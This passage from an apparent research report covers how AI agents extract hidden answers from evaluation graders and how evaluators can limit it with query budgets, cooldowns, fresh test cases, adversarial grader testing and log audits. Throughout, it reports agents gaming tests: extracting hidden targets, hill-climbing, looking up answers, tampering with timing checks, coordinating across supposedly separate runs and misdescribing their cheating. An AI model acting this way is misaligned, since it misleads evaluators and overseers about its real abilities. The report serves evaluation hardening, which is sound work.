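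Sources disagree somewhat about how common overfitting is in these contests. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the group that designed Thresholdout, says that comparing the two Kaggle scores "frequently reveals significant overfitting". But it cites particular competitions and forum discussions, so the later meta-analysis is stronger evidence about what usually happens.

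But the meta-analysis is weak evidence about agents that try to extract labels, because most contestants had no reason to try. The final ranking used other cases, so extracted public labels barely helped. Whitehill, for example, got a perfect score on a public leaderboard but placed 225th in the final ranking. An agent has a much stronger incentive to extract labels if its final score comes from the same hidden target it has been querying. The cylinder agent in *EdgeBench* was scored this way, and it extracted the answers.

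The Kaggle results still help evaluators decide how much protection to add. If the final score comes from a held-out test, an evaluator can probably give more detailed feedback safely, since extracting answers would mostly waste the agent's time.

### Trials on AI agents

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a stricter Ladder on agents built with Claude Opus. The agents trained models on eight datasets, including census records, images and text. One group saw each model's numerical score on a validation set, while the other learned only whether the model had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well or slightly better on held-out data.

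The agents seem to have needed little more than the direction of each change. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between quite different approaches, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. The agents also had their own training data, so they didn't rely on the grader for every detail. An agent without such data could lose more when the grader reports less.

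One-bit feedback also has a better guarantee if the evaluator limits both queries and improvements. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 queries and seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 queries in about 14 million ways, which is only about 24 bits of information. For 1,000 hidden cases, 200 queries and seven improvements, their general formula bounds the score's error at about 12 percentage points, compared with about 34 for the original Ladder. However, an agent gets no feedback after its seventh improvement.

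This is good evidence that the Ladder needn't hold back honest agents, but it doesn't test the Ladder's protection, because Bertran and colleagues gave the agents a neutral instruction to try a range of approaches, and even the agents that saw full scores didn't overfit. Allouah and Duchi's attacks were fixed scripts, and no published trial appears to have had an AI agent try to extract labels through a Ladder or to have tested Thresholdout on AI agents.

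### How much less detailed feedback costs

Reporting less can reduce an agent's success much more when the agent has no other way to find its mistakes. Yen and colleagues measured this with Seq@K, the share of tasks a model solves within *K* attempts when it gets feedback after each failure. The table shows their results for five attempts at HumanEval Pro, a set of programming tasks. In the first column, the model makes five independent attempts and sees no feedback.

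| Model | No feedback | Told only that it failed | Shown failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 62% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 33% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34% | 38% | 58% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 33% | 33% | 46% |

Only Sonnet improved much when told that its program had failed, probably because it could work out the reason itself. All four models improved when shown the tests. On MBPP Pro, a similar benchmark, the same models averaged 55%, 62% and 85%.

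On a benchmark of specialised knowledge, Yen and colleagues measured how often a model later met requirements it had missed at first. It met 36.5% of them through independent attempts and 34.4% when it was told only that it had failed. Written criticism did no better, at 36.8%, when the critic hadn't seen the marking scheme, but the model met 73.8% when the critic had seen it.

Verdicts on each requirement can also help models solve many more tasks. On AdvancedIF, which tests whether models follow complex instructions, seven models solved between 50% and 83% of tasks in five independent attempts. When they could see from the grader's raw output which requirements they had failed, they solved between 93% and 100%.

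These differences probably overstate what honest agents lose, because the detailed feedback reveals part of what the grader checks. The programming feedback showed up to two failed tests with their expected outputs, and the grader then used the same tests on the next attempt. Yen and colleagues told the models not to hard-code those cases but didn't score the finished programs on fresh tests, so some of the gain could come from fitting the programs to the tests.

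Detailed feedback can also make up for a badly specified task. In 15 of the 100 original programming tasks, the tests called a function that the instructions never named, so a model had to guess the name or learn it from the feedback. Yen and colleagues excluded those tasks from the comparison. An evaluator who withholds test details needs to make sure the instructions contain everything needed to write a correct program.

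An evaluator with enough cases can split them and give detailed feedback only on those that don't count towards the score. The agent can then debug on one set while the grader reports little or nothing about the other. The final score is less precise because it uses fewer cases. With 1,000 cases, using half for feedback raises the standard error of an 80% score from about 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points.

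## Limiting queries and changing the hidden targets

Reducing the detail in each reply slows extraction, but an agent with enough queries can often still recover the hidden answer. An evaluator can also limit the number of queries, or change the hidden target so that earlier replies stop being useful.

### Setting a limit from the counting bound

The counting bound gives a limit in four steps:

1. Estimate the chance *p* that the agent could name the target without any feedback. The target then holds *H* = log₂(1/*p*) bits.
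2. Count the replies the agent can tell apart, including side channels. If there are *m*, each reply carries at most log₂ *m* bits.
3. Choose the highest chance of extraction to accept, written as 1 in 2ˢ.
4. Allow at most (*H* − *s*) / log₂ *m* queries, rounded down.

Four scores between 0.000 and 1.000 carry up to 39.9 bits, enough for a 91% chance of guessing a 40-bit target. Keeping that chance to about 1 in 1,000 requires setting *s* to 10, which allows three queries. An honest agent can't do much debugging in three queries, so a query limit alone protects this target only if the evaluator gives up most of the benefit of feedback.

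The table shows the largest limit that keeps the chance of extraction below 1 in 1,000. The last column applies if the agent can narrow a trillion candidates to about a million before its first query.

| Reply | Limit with 40 bits unknown | Limit with 20 bits unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 30 | 10 |
| Score with one decimal | 8 | 2 |
| Score with two decimals | 4 | 1 |
| Score with three decimals | 3 | 1 |

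The agent's prior is the hardest number to estimate. One way is to run a strong agent on similar tasks without feedback. If its first submission is right 1% of the time, the targets hold at most 6.6 bits on average, and the formula allows no queries. In that case, it is more useful to calculate how much the replies could raise the success rate. By the counting bound, three yes/no replies could raise it from 1% to at most 8%, assuming no agent could do better than 1% unaided. A single score reported to three decimal places could in principle raise it to 100%.

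The formula is too strict for some graders. An agent that can only guess a stored 40-bit answer has about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it within 1,000 guesses. The limit of 30 is realistic when the agent submits programs that run on a hidden input.

Limiting queries also works well when the hidden set is large. On 1,000 coin-flip labels, a weighted vote of random lists reaches only about 54% accuracy after ten exact scores, while coin weighing reaches 83% after 200.

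### Cooldowns and penalties

A cooldown is a minimum wait between submissions, so the number of submissions it allows grows with the length of the run. A wait of 120 seconds, which *EdgeBench* used on one task, allows 360 submissions in 12 hours. At that rate, the agent that reconstructed the cylinder flow would have needed a little over 13 hours for its 400 submissions.

University courses have tried cooldowns and penalties on students who submit code to automated graders. Studies of these courses show how such rules affect students' work, but they didn't measure extraction.

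*First Try, No (Autograder) Warm Up* (Butler and Herman, 2023) compared two semesters of a computer architecture course. In the first, students could make one full-credit submission every 12 hours. In the second, they had two full-credit submissions, and each one after that was worth less. The share of students whose first submission was correct rose significantly on 7 of 16 lab parts, by 9 to 24 percentage points. Students preferred the 12-hour limit by 166 to 82. Many said it would make them start early, but often because they wanted more attempts and planned to test their code with the grader, a habit the instructors hoped to discourage.

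Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues, in *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY* (2021), replaced a 12-hour wait with a penalty. Whenever a pair of students submitted code that scored lower than their previous version, they permanently lost half the difference, although the instructors forgave each pair's worst drop. The average number of submissions per pair fell from 9.0 to 4.6. This probably overstates the effect, because the earlier figure includes versions that students hadn't asked to have graded.

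The median mark barely changed, from 97% to 96%, but the mean fell from 92% to 82%. Twelve groups stopped at 90 to 95% because they didn't want to risk a penalty, and another waited so long to submit that it missed the deadline. An agent that tries to avoid a penalty might also stop too early.

Honest learners may not need many replies. *A Comparison of Immediate and Scheduled Feedback in Introductory Programming Projects* (Leinonen, Denny and Whalley, 2022) describes a course that gave feedback only twice before the final deadline. The next year's students got immediate feedback, with two free submissions per task and a growing penalty after that. Average marks were almost the same, at 86.8% and 88.7%, and more students found the scheduled feedback helpful. This is weak evidence, because the projects differed and the pandemic disrupted the second course.

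Penalizing drops in score is well suited to preventing extraction, because an agent that probes a target sends many submissions that score lower than the one before. In a coin-weighing attack on a grader that reports exact totals for 1,000 coin-flip labels, about half the submissions do so, by 1.8 points on average. If the grader deducts half the size of each drop, the deductions over 250 queries exceed 100 points, enough to cancel the agent's entire score.

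The agent could reduce the penalty by testing one label at a time and undoing each mistake in its next submission. It would lose only about 12 points recovering every label this way, but it would need 1,000 queries. A limit of a few hundred queries would stop it from recovering them all, so the two rules work better together than either does alone.

### Agents that share replies

A limit of three queries protects a target only if it applies to the combined queries of everyone who can share replies. With three-decimal scores, four queries can identify most 40-bit targets, so two agents with two queries each have enough between them. Agents don't always need to communicate between queries. For example, nine agents could each send one of the nine submissions that reveal a four-digit code, then compare replies.

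In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart shared what they had learned about a benchmark's scorer, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Evaluators should therefore set one query budget for each target, not for each agent or session. It has to cover parallel copies of an agent, several accounts held by one user, later runs that can read earlier notes, and models trained on the transcripts.

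Erasing an agent's memory between attempts prevents it from combining the grader's replies across attempts, but the agent also loses what it has learned honestly. *EdgeBench* tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, with 12 hours for each. One continuous run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six separate two-hour runs scored 36.1. Some of this 6.9-point difference could come from fitting the work to hidden targets, which also requires remembering earlier replies.

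### Drawing new cases for every query

If the grader uses new cases for every query, the agent can't build up information about any particular case. It can learn only what the cases have in common, which is what an honest agent should learn. For example, tuning a walking robot to one obstacle course helps little if the next query uses a different course.

This works best when the grader can produce new cases and their right answers cheaply:

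| Task | Can the grader draw new cases? |
|---|---|
| Control a simulated robot or play a randomly generated game | Yes, by changing the seed |
| Write a program that matches a reference program | Yes, by running the reference on new inputs |
| Solve maths problems built from a template | Yes, by changing the numbers |
| Predict labels assigned by experts | Only until the labelled cases run out |
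| Count the defective parts in one archive | No |

The agent also needs to submit something that can run on new cases, such as a program. If the agent submits a list of answers instead, the grader has to send it new inputs before every query.

Drawing cases at random from a fixed pool only delays extraction. Suppose a grader has 10,000 labelled cases, uses 100 of them for each query and reveals their labels. After 100 queries, the agent has seen about 63% of the pool. The grader could retire each case after using it, but it would run out of cases after 100 queries.

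Changing only the numbers in a problem may not be enough. *How Much Randomization is Needed to Deter Collaborative Cheating on Asynchronous Exams?* (Chen, West and Zilles, 2018) studied a course in which 425 students took each exam at different times over several days. Some exam problems came from the homework, where students could practise them with new numbers. The researchers flagged students who practised those problems unusually often after the exam opened, since this suggested that someone had told them what was on it.

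The flagged students scored about 13 percentage points higher than the others on problems that everyone received, even though each student's version used different numbers. The advantage fell to 2 or 3 points when the exam chose each student's problem from a pool of two or four. Silva, West and Zilles (2020) also found that randomised questions reduced the advantage of students who took an exam at different times.

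These students may have learned to solve the problems they practised, so they could pass a fresh-target test that changed only the numbers. But their scores would overstate how well they knew the rest of the course. An evaluator who wants to measure a broad skill needs to vary the kind of problem as well as its details.

New cases also make it harder for an honest agent to see whether a change helped. In the earlier example, a change that fixed 20 of 1,000 cases and broke 10 raised the score by one point. If the program gets about 80% of cases right and the grader uses 1,000 new cases for the second score, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The better program will then score lower about three times in ten.

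An agent can exploit this variation by resubmitting until it gets lucky, as in the NetHack case. To prevent this, the evaluator should score the final submission on another new set instead of keeping the best score so far.

### Using a held-out test once

A held-out test gives less protection once someone uses its result to guide another attempt. A developer who sees the score, changes the agent's instructions and reruns the test has in effect queried it on the agent's behalf.

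When developers see only the total score, it overstates accuracy mostly because they pick the luckiest version. Suppose 20 versions of an agent each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors on 1,000 cases. The highest score among them will average about 82.4%. With 200 versions, it will average about 83.5%.

Detailed results can do much more harm. If the developer reads the failed cases and adds advice about them to the agent's instructions, the next score partly measures that advice. Reading the failed cases even once can therefore spoil the test for later versions, even though the first score was valid.

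An evaluator with 5,000 hidden cases could divide them into five tests of 1,000 and use a new one for each major version. Developers could use the old tests for debugging. Each score would be less precise, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points at 80% accuracy, compared with 0.6 if every test used all 5,000 cases.

### How EdgeBench grades submissions

*EdgeBench* combines several of these measures in a system called SForge. Each task has two containers, isolated environments with their own files. The agent works in one, which holds the starting code, documentation and tools for checking its own work. The other, the judge container, holds the hidden cases and grading scripts.

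A submission goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends its work to a judge server outside both containers. The server authenticates the session, enforces the submission budget and cooldown, and adds the work to a queue.
2. The server copies the work into a new judge container and runs the hidden evaluation.
3. The server returns only the feedback defined for that task.
4. The system destroys the judge container, so the submission can't leave files there for a later one to find.

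The agent can keep working while it waits for slow evaluations. The system's regular hidden scoring uses snapshots of the agent's work, so it also records progress between submissions.

After finding the exploits described earlier, the developers reduced or combined feedback that could reveal hidden targets and added submission budgets and cooldowns. They also extended the integrity checks to every folder agents could write to, and turned off network access on tasks with public data or solutions. In one such task, an agent tried to search the web for the stock-market data it was supposed to predict, but the network block stopped it.

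For tasks that involve chance, the judge now uses a set of hidden seeds instead of one. This makes tuning harder because a policy has to do well on all of them. But if the judge reuses the same set, an agent can still tune its policy to the average score, so new seeds for every query would be safer.

The developers acknowledge that these controls "do not eliminate every adaptive attack", and one of their case studies suggests why. GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave using data from the Hanford and Livingston detectors. The hidden target never changed, and the agent made 224 submissions in 12 hours despite a 120-second cooldown.

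The judge scored five parts of the analysis. If the agent saw each score to one decimal place on a scale of 0 to 100, a reply could carry up to 50 bits, and all 224 replies together could carry about 11,000. The counting bound can't rule out extraction with a budget that large.

The agent's total score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. Its reconstruction of the Hanford signal reached 95, but its reconstruction of the Livingston signal reached only 57. We might expect a sound general method to do well on both, so the agent may have partly fitted the Hanford result to the judge's replies. The Livingston signal could also have been harder. Running the finished program on data from another gravitational wave would help distinguish these explanations.

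A stricter limit on submissions could have lowered the score. The best score after about four hours was 52.3, so an agent that submitted at the same pace but was allowed only a third as many submissions would have missed nearly 15 points. But only 27 of the 224 submissions improved the best score by at least 0.1 points, and an agent allowed fewer might have used them more carefully. Across the whole benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.5 while submitting less often.

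### Rewards in training

A model can also extract answers during training, when rewards change its weights. If it attempts each problem 16 times on each of ten passes through the training data, the grader gives 160 yes/no rewards for each hidden answer. By the counting bound, these could carry up to 160 bits, far more than most short answers contain.

In practice, the model learns much less from each reward, because "wrong" rules out only the answer it just gave. It has to produce the right answer at least once before training can reinforce it:

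| Chance of producing the answer on each attempt | Chance of at least one success in 160 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 2⁴⁰ | About 1 in 7 billion |

After a response succeeds once, training makes it more likely on later passes, so the model could eventually give the answer reliably without being able to derive it.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) describes the same condition for mistakes in an answer key. Training can reinforce a wrong answer only if the model can produce it when sampling responses.

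Experiments show that models can learn particular answers from rewards. The closest one, in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), replaced some right answers in the training data with wrong ones. On the MATH set of competition problems, a Llama model's training rewards followed almost the same curve no matter how many answers were wrong. Valid reasoning wouldn't normally lead to those wrong answers, so the model must have learned many of them from the rewards.

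However, the researchers chose the wrong answer the model already gave most often, which made it easy to reinforce. No published experiment appears to have measured how many rewards a model needs to learn an answer it rarely gives.

Other studies show that models improve on their training problems without improving on new ones. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), researchers trained a model on MATH for 20 passes. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while its accuracy on validation problems stayed near 72%. The model may have memorised answers or become more consistent at solving those particular problems.

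This kind of gap can appear even when there is no hidden answer to extract. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) used Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks code against a formal specification. The model received about 106 verdicts on each problem over 13 passes. Its final reward was 0.752 on the training problems and 0.539 on the validation problems. The verifier needs no reference solution, so the gap more likely comes from the model specialising in its training problems.

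The validation reward had peaked at 0.581 earlier in the run. The researchers measured it every five steps, so the peak was the best of at least 86 results up to that point. A developer who kept the version with the peak reward would need another held-out test to get an unbiased score.

Memorising a training answer doesn't necessarily damage a model's other abilities. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained a model on a single maths problem. After 1,860 steps, its responses to that problem mixed correct working with meaningless text, yet it still wrote normal solutions to test problems and got 74% of them right. The model's general ability could still be judged from its test score, but hardly at all from a score on the training problem.

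Changing which parts of a response training reinforces may also help. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) leaves the final answer out of the training update, so the reward reinforces only the reasoning before it. But the researchers tested this method without reference answers, and a model could still learn to state a memorised answer in its reasoning.

Where a generator can supply new problems, changing them on every pass avoids most of the build-up of feedback on any one answer. Ten different problems with 16 attempts each still produce 160 rewards, but only 16 for each answer. If the model has a 1% chance of producing a given answer on each attempt, its chance of finding that answer is 15% in 16 attempts, compared with 80% in 160. Memorising the answer also won't help on the next pass.

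## Testing the grader before use and auditing scores afterwards

An evaluator can find many of a grader's leaks by attacking it before any agent uses it. Some leaks will remain, so the evaluator also needs to check the scores afterwards.

### Attacking the grader before release

A test before release can follow four steps:

1. Submit work that takes no effort, such as an empty file, the same answer for every case or a copy of the input. The best of these scores is the floor.
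2. Run a simple program that knows only the submission format and tries to infer the hidden target from the feedback.
3. Run a capable agent with instructions to get full marks without doing the task, as Epoch AI did with MirrorCode.
4. Repair whatever these attacks exploited, check that honest solutions still pass, and start again.

To test a grader before use, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends running an agent that gives empty responses on every task and treating any score above zero as a flaw. But empty responses alone don't show how high an agent can score without solving the task. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a chemistry task in which the agent had to name the ingredients of a given product, and the grader measured how similar they were to the true ones. Submitting the product as its own ingredient scored 0.67, while honest wrong answers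 averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

The program in the second step has no access to the task's data, so any score above the floor must come from the grader's feedback. The right attack depends on what the grader returns. For example, coin weighing suits exact totals, and removing one element at a time suits a rubric score.

The program should have the same query budget as the agents. It should also attack several dummy targets drawn from the same source, which averages out luck and keeps the real answers secret. If the program clearly beats the floor, the evaluator can report less or allow fewer queries, then run the program again.

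A low score from this program is weaker evidence than a high one because a real agent, unlike the program, starts with some idea of the answer. The evaluator can allow for this by giving the program an honest model's predictions as a starting point and measuring how much the feedback improves them.

### Agents told to cheat

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) carried out the third step on 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. They told three models to pass each task's grader without solving the task, and didn't show them the grader's code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%.

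*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. Both papers report the same 3,632 cheating runs, so the higher figure probably comes from counting the tasks differently.

Zhong and colleagues then automated the repairs with three language-model agents:

- A hacker tries to pass the grader without solving the task. It gets up to three attempts per round.
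- A fixer changes the grader to block the exploit.
- A solver attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver passes.

The loop ends when the hacker fails or the budget runs out. In both studies, a weaker model ran the loop and a stronger one then attacked the repaired grader. The benchmarks include KernelBench, which tests writing fast programs for graphics processors, and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work.

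| Test | Successful attacks, before and after | Honest attempts that pass, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, one KernelBench task | 76% and 0% | 98% and 98% |
| Zhong and colleagues, 77 Terminal-Bench tasks | 39% and 17% | 76% and 65% |
| Zeng and colleagues, 102 Terminal-Bench tasks | 70% and 12% | 93% and 91% |
| The same 102 tasks, attacker reads the grader's code | 99% and 63% | 93% and 91% |

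The last row suggests that the repairs make flaws harder to find without removing all of them. An attacker that could read the repaired grader still succeeded nearly two-thirds of the time.

Repairs can also block honest work. The 98% in the first row required a further correction because the grader from the KernelBench loop stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution. Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a single reference solution to save compute. That solution never used the standard method of loading custom code, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that method.

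To guard against this, Zeng and colleagues have a reviewer check each repair, require that known honest solutions still pass, and have a new solver attempt the task from scratch. Without these checks, the honest pass rate fell to 71%.

Letting the hacker read the grader's code helps it find flaws that a stronger model might later find unaided. One KernelBench hacker noticed that the score was the reference program's running time divided by the submission's, so it slowed down the reference and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Agents that couldn't read the code never found this trick in 49 attempts on the same task.

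Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a tool that audits whole benchmarks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, a nine-line file changed every test result to a pass. On WebArena, which tests web browsing, the grader for many tasks only checked whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the text, so one answer listing every number from 0 to 999 along with "yes" and "no" passed.

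They then alternated attacks and repairs. On four benchmarks, this cut the share of tasks BenchJack could exploit from near 100% to under 10%, and two of the four reached zero within three rounds. On the other benchmarks, the repairs usually stopped the original exploit, but BenchJack found new ones. Patching the code can't fix these benchmarks' design problems, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

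All of these studies measure cheating in general, not just extraction, and most of the exploits tamper with the grader or satisfy a weak check. Three graded attempts per round are also too few for most of the extraction methods described earlier. A grader can therefore withstand this kind of attack and still reveal its answers to an agent with 200 queries, so the query-only program is a separate step.

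### Signs of extraction in the logs

To audit a score afterwards, the evaluator needs every submission and reply, the commands the agent ran between them, and the final files. Several patterns suggest extraction, but each can also have an honest explanation:

| Sign | What it may mean | Honest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Code that calls the grader in a loop | An automated search for the answer | A comparison of a few model settings |
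| Submissions that differ in one element | The agent is isolating one hidden value | A test of one bug fix |
| Submissions that can't be right, such as all zeros | A baseline for later calculations | A check of the file format |
| Stored answers in the final code | A lookup table | Constants or saved results that the task allows |
| A rising grader score with no gain on local checks | Fitting to the hidden cases | Local checks that miss something important |

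Combining signs makes them more useful. Wiedmann and colleagues flagged a run as likely hill-climbing if the agent called the scoring tool at least five times and at least half of the repeated calls came after it had only edited files, without running any code. An agent that changes its answers without computing anything new is probably guessing. This rule produced the 4.4% rate given earlier. Most of the flagged runs were on one astronomy task, where some agents called the tool up to 111 times while adjusting the last step of their method.

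This rule would miss an agent that writes a script to generate its guesses, because the script runs before each call. It would therefore miss most of the automated attacks in this report. A search for grader calls inside loops would catch many of them.

Stored answers can also be hard to spot. In the quantum error-correction run described earlier, the submitted program contained a real search that the grader never triggered, so an evaluator who only read the code might have accepted the program. Running it and recording which parts execute would reveal the stored answer.

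A model that reviews runs should have access to the files. Fei and colleagues compared two such reviewers with human experts on 50 research runs. The one that could open files and run code found 81% of the failures the experts had marked, and the one that read only the transcript found 64%. The first also had a detailed marking guide, so file access may explain only part of the difference.

Evaluators should read a random sample of the runs that show none of these signs. If they read 50 and find no extraction, the true rate among such runs could still be as high as about 6%, with 95% confidence.

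### Re-scoring on fresh targets

Logs can show how an agent worked, but the evaluator needs the fresh-target test to measure how much the agent's score depended on the original target. The evaluator has to allow for sampling error when interpreting the difference between the original and fresh-target scores.

Suppose a program passes 920 of the 1,000 cases it was tuned on and 880 of 1,000 fresh ones. The gap is 4 percentage points, and its standard error is

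√(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013.

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 1.4 to 6.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. With only 200 fresh cases and the same pass rates, the interval would run from −0.8 to 8.8 points, and the evaluator couldn't rule out chance. The evaluator would need at least about 310 fresh cases to distinguish a gap of this size from chance.

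The fresh cases might also be slightly harder. The agent's first submission is a useful control because the agent wrote it before seeing any feedback:

| Submission | Original cases passed | Fresh cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 850 | 840 |
| Final | 920 | 880 |
| Gain | 70 | 40 |

The agent gained 7 points on the original cases but only 4 on the fresh ones, so about 3 points of the improvement didn't carry over. The evaluator estimates the uncertainty in that difference by counting the cases whose results changed. Suppose the final version fixed 90 original cases and broke 20, and fixed 70 fresh cases and broke 30. The 3-point difference then has a standard error of about 1.4 points and a 95% interval from 0.2 to 5.8.

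This is moderate evidence that the agent fitted its work to the hidden cases, although most of the gain was real. Some of the 3 points may instead come from keeping the luckiest of many versions, and the evaluator would need the transcript to tell the two apart.

Fresh cases have to differ in ways that matter. In a compiler task described in *Avalon-M1*, the grader tried to catch lookup tables by renaming variables and changing the spacing in its test programs. One agent built a table that ignored names and spacing. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. When the developers rewrote the programs more deeply, for example by adding redundant brackets, the table failed on 98.6% of them. They concluded that only newly generated programs would solve the problem completely. (The agent had got its answers from an existing compiler, not from the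 grader's replies, but a table of extracted answers could ignore the same changes.)

### How well the detectors work

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect cheating on 154 hard programming problems: held-out tests, a language-model judge that read the final code, and a check for edits to the test files. The agents could read and change the visible tests.

GPT-5 worked well as a judge on problems with a clear specification, raising one false alarm and missing no known case of cheating. But there were only 12 confirmed cases in total, and people reviewed few of the programs that no detector had flagged, so the judge could have missed some.

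Held-out tests added little. Fourteen programs passed every visible test and failed at least one held-out test:

| What the program did | Programs |
|---|---|
| Cheated, for example by storing test answers | 7 |
| Used a shortcut that works for only some inputs | 3 |
| Made an honest attempt that was too slow or missed an unusual case | 4 |

Three other programs used shortcuts that passed the held-out tests too. Both kinds of error arose because Gabor and colleagues held out at most ten tests per problem, chosen at random from the existing suite. With so few tests, one hard test can make an honest program look suspicious. Because the held-out tests have the same gaps as the visible ones, a program that prints 0 for every large input can pass both sets if 0 is usually right. Some agents stored answers to only a few tests and failed the visible suite anyway, so comparing the two scores couldn't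 catch them.

Despite these results, held-out tests can still help against extraction. A large set of fresh cases would expose tuning like the walking robot's, which a judge that reads only the final code would probably miss. Judges may also do worse on larger programs. Gabor and colleagues note that *ImpossibleBench* found judges much less accurate on software repairs than on short programming problems.

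CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, used a language model to search the transcripts of its past evaluations, and people checked each successful case it found:

| Benchmark | Confirmed cheating |
|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 security challenges | Three answers found online by GPT-5 and one by o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 software repairs | Two fixes copied from newer code by o3, and five programs fitted to the tests by o4-mini |
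| CVE-Bench, 15 software attacks | Several tasks passed without using the intended vulnerability |

CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cases. It also found that failed attempts were much more common than successes. Every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, and none guessed right. Evaluators who review only successful runs would miss these attempts, which can be a sign that a model will probably exploit a more informative grader.

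Asking a model about its own behaviour is not a reliable check for cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. When asked afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026).

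### Telling agents not to cheat

Evaluators can also try to prevent cheating with instructions. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 22 models and 23 Cybench challenges in *Every Model Cheats*, a study by the security company Dreadnode. In one prompt, they did not mention cheating. In a standard prompt, they asked for a legitimate solution. In a severe prompt, they listed forbidden actions, told the model that the evaluation was monitored and threatened automatic failure.

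| Prompt | Tasks with attempted cheating | Passes that involved cheating | Tasks solved without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33.0% | 78 | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 30 | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 11 | 34.4% |

Claude Opus 4.8 went from attempting to cheat on 65% of tasks to none under the severe prompt. A task on which a model cheated can't count as an honest solution, even if the model could have solved it. When the model stops cheating, some of those tasks move into the last column, so the rise in honest solutions doesn't necessarily mean that the models became more capable or tried harder.

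The kind of cheating also changed. Under the severe prompt, cases of searching the web for answers fell from 161 to 25, but cases of looking for answers in the test environment rose from 15 to 20, even though the prompt explicitly forbade this. Seven models looked for answers in the test environment under the severe prompt but not when they were given no instruction.

Differences between individual models are less reliable, because Kouremetis and colleagues ran each combination of model, task and prompt only once. They estimate that chance alone can make two runs of the same model differ by about four of the 23 tasks. That could explain why a few models seemed to cheat more when told not to.

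The study provides little direct evidence about extraction, since the grader checked each answer only after the run had ended. Other results on instructions also vary widely, from near-elimination of cheating in *Chasing the Public Score* to no improvement in METR's 2025 tests. Instructions take little effort to add, so they are worth including, but the grader should be safe without them. They should specify which uses of feedback the evaluator allows. For example, they could allow an agent to use a failed test to find a bug but not to work out and store the expected answer. Specifying this also makes suspicious runs easier to classify later.

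### What to publish with a score

A reader can't judge a score from a grader that gave feedback without knowing how much the agent could have learned. An evaluator should publish:

- The number of queries against each hidden target, including those from parallel agents and earlier runs that shared notes.
- The exact feedback. McFadyen and colleagues describe the reply in each of their test conditions, including the fact that a correct answer ended the run without a message on tasks marked right or wrong. This lets a reader count the possible replies.
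- The floor. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), agents rank experiments by their results, and the benchmark's developers report that leaving the experiments in the order given scores 0.030 on average.
- The score on fresh targets, with its confidence interval and the number of cases.
- The results with suspect runs counted as failures, left out and counted as passes.

The last item matters because the choice can decide the result, as it did for METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, and an audit finds that 12 of those passes are suspect:

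| Treatment of suspect runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 48 of 100 | 48% |
| Leave out | 48 of 88 | 55% |
| Count as passes | 60 of 100 | 60% |

The range can be much wider. In the Dreadnode study, GPT-5.4 passed 10 of 23 challenges when it had no instruction about cheating, but it cheated on eight of those. Its success rate was therefore 43% with the cheated passes and 9% without them.

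The evaluator also needs to publish the rule for calling a run suspect, because the measured rate depends on it. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), three model judges assessed 45 answers written to exploit a marking scheme. The measured exploit rate was 33% (15 answers) if all three judges had to agree, 62% (28) if at least two had to agree, and 80% (36) if one judge was enough.
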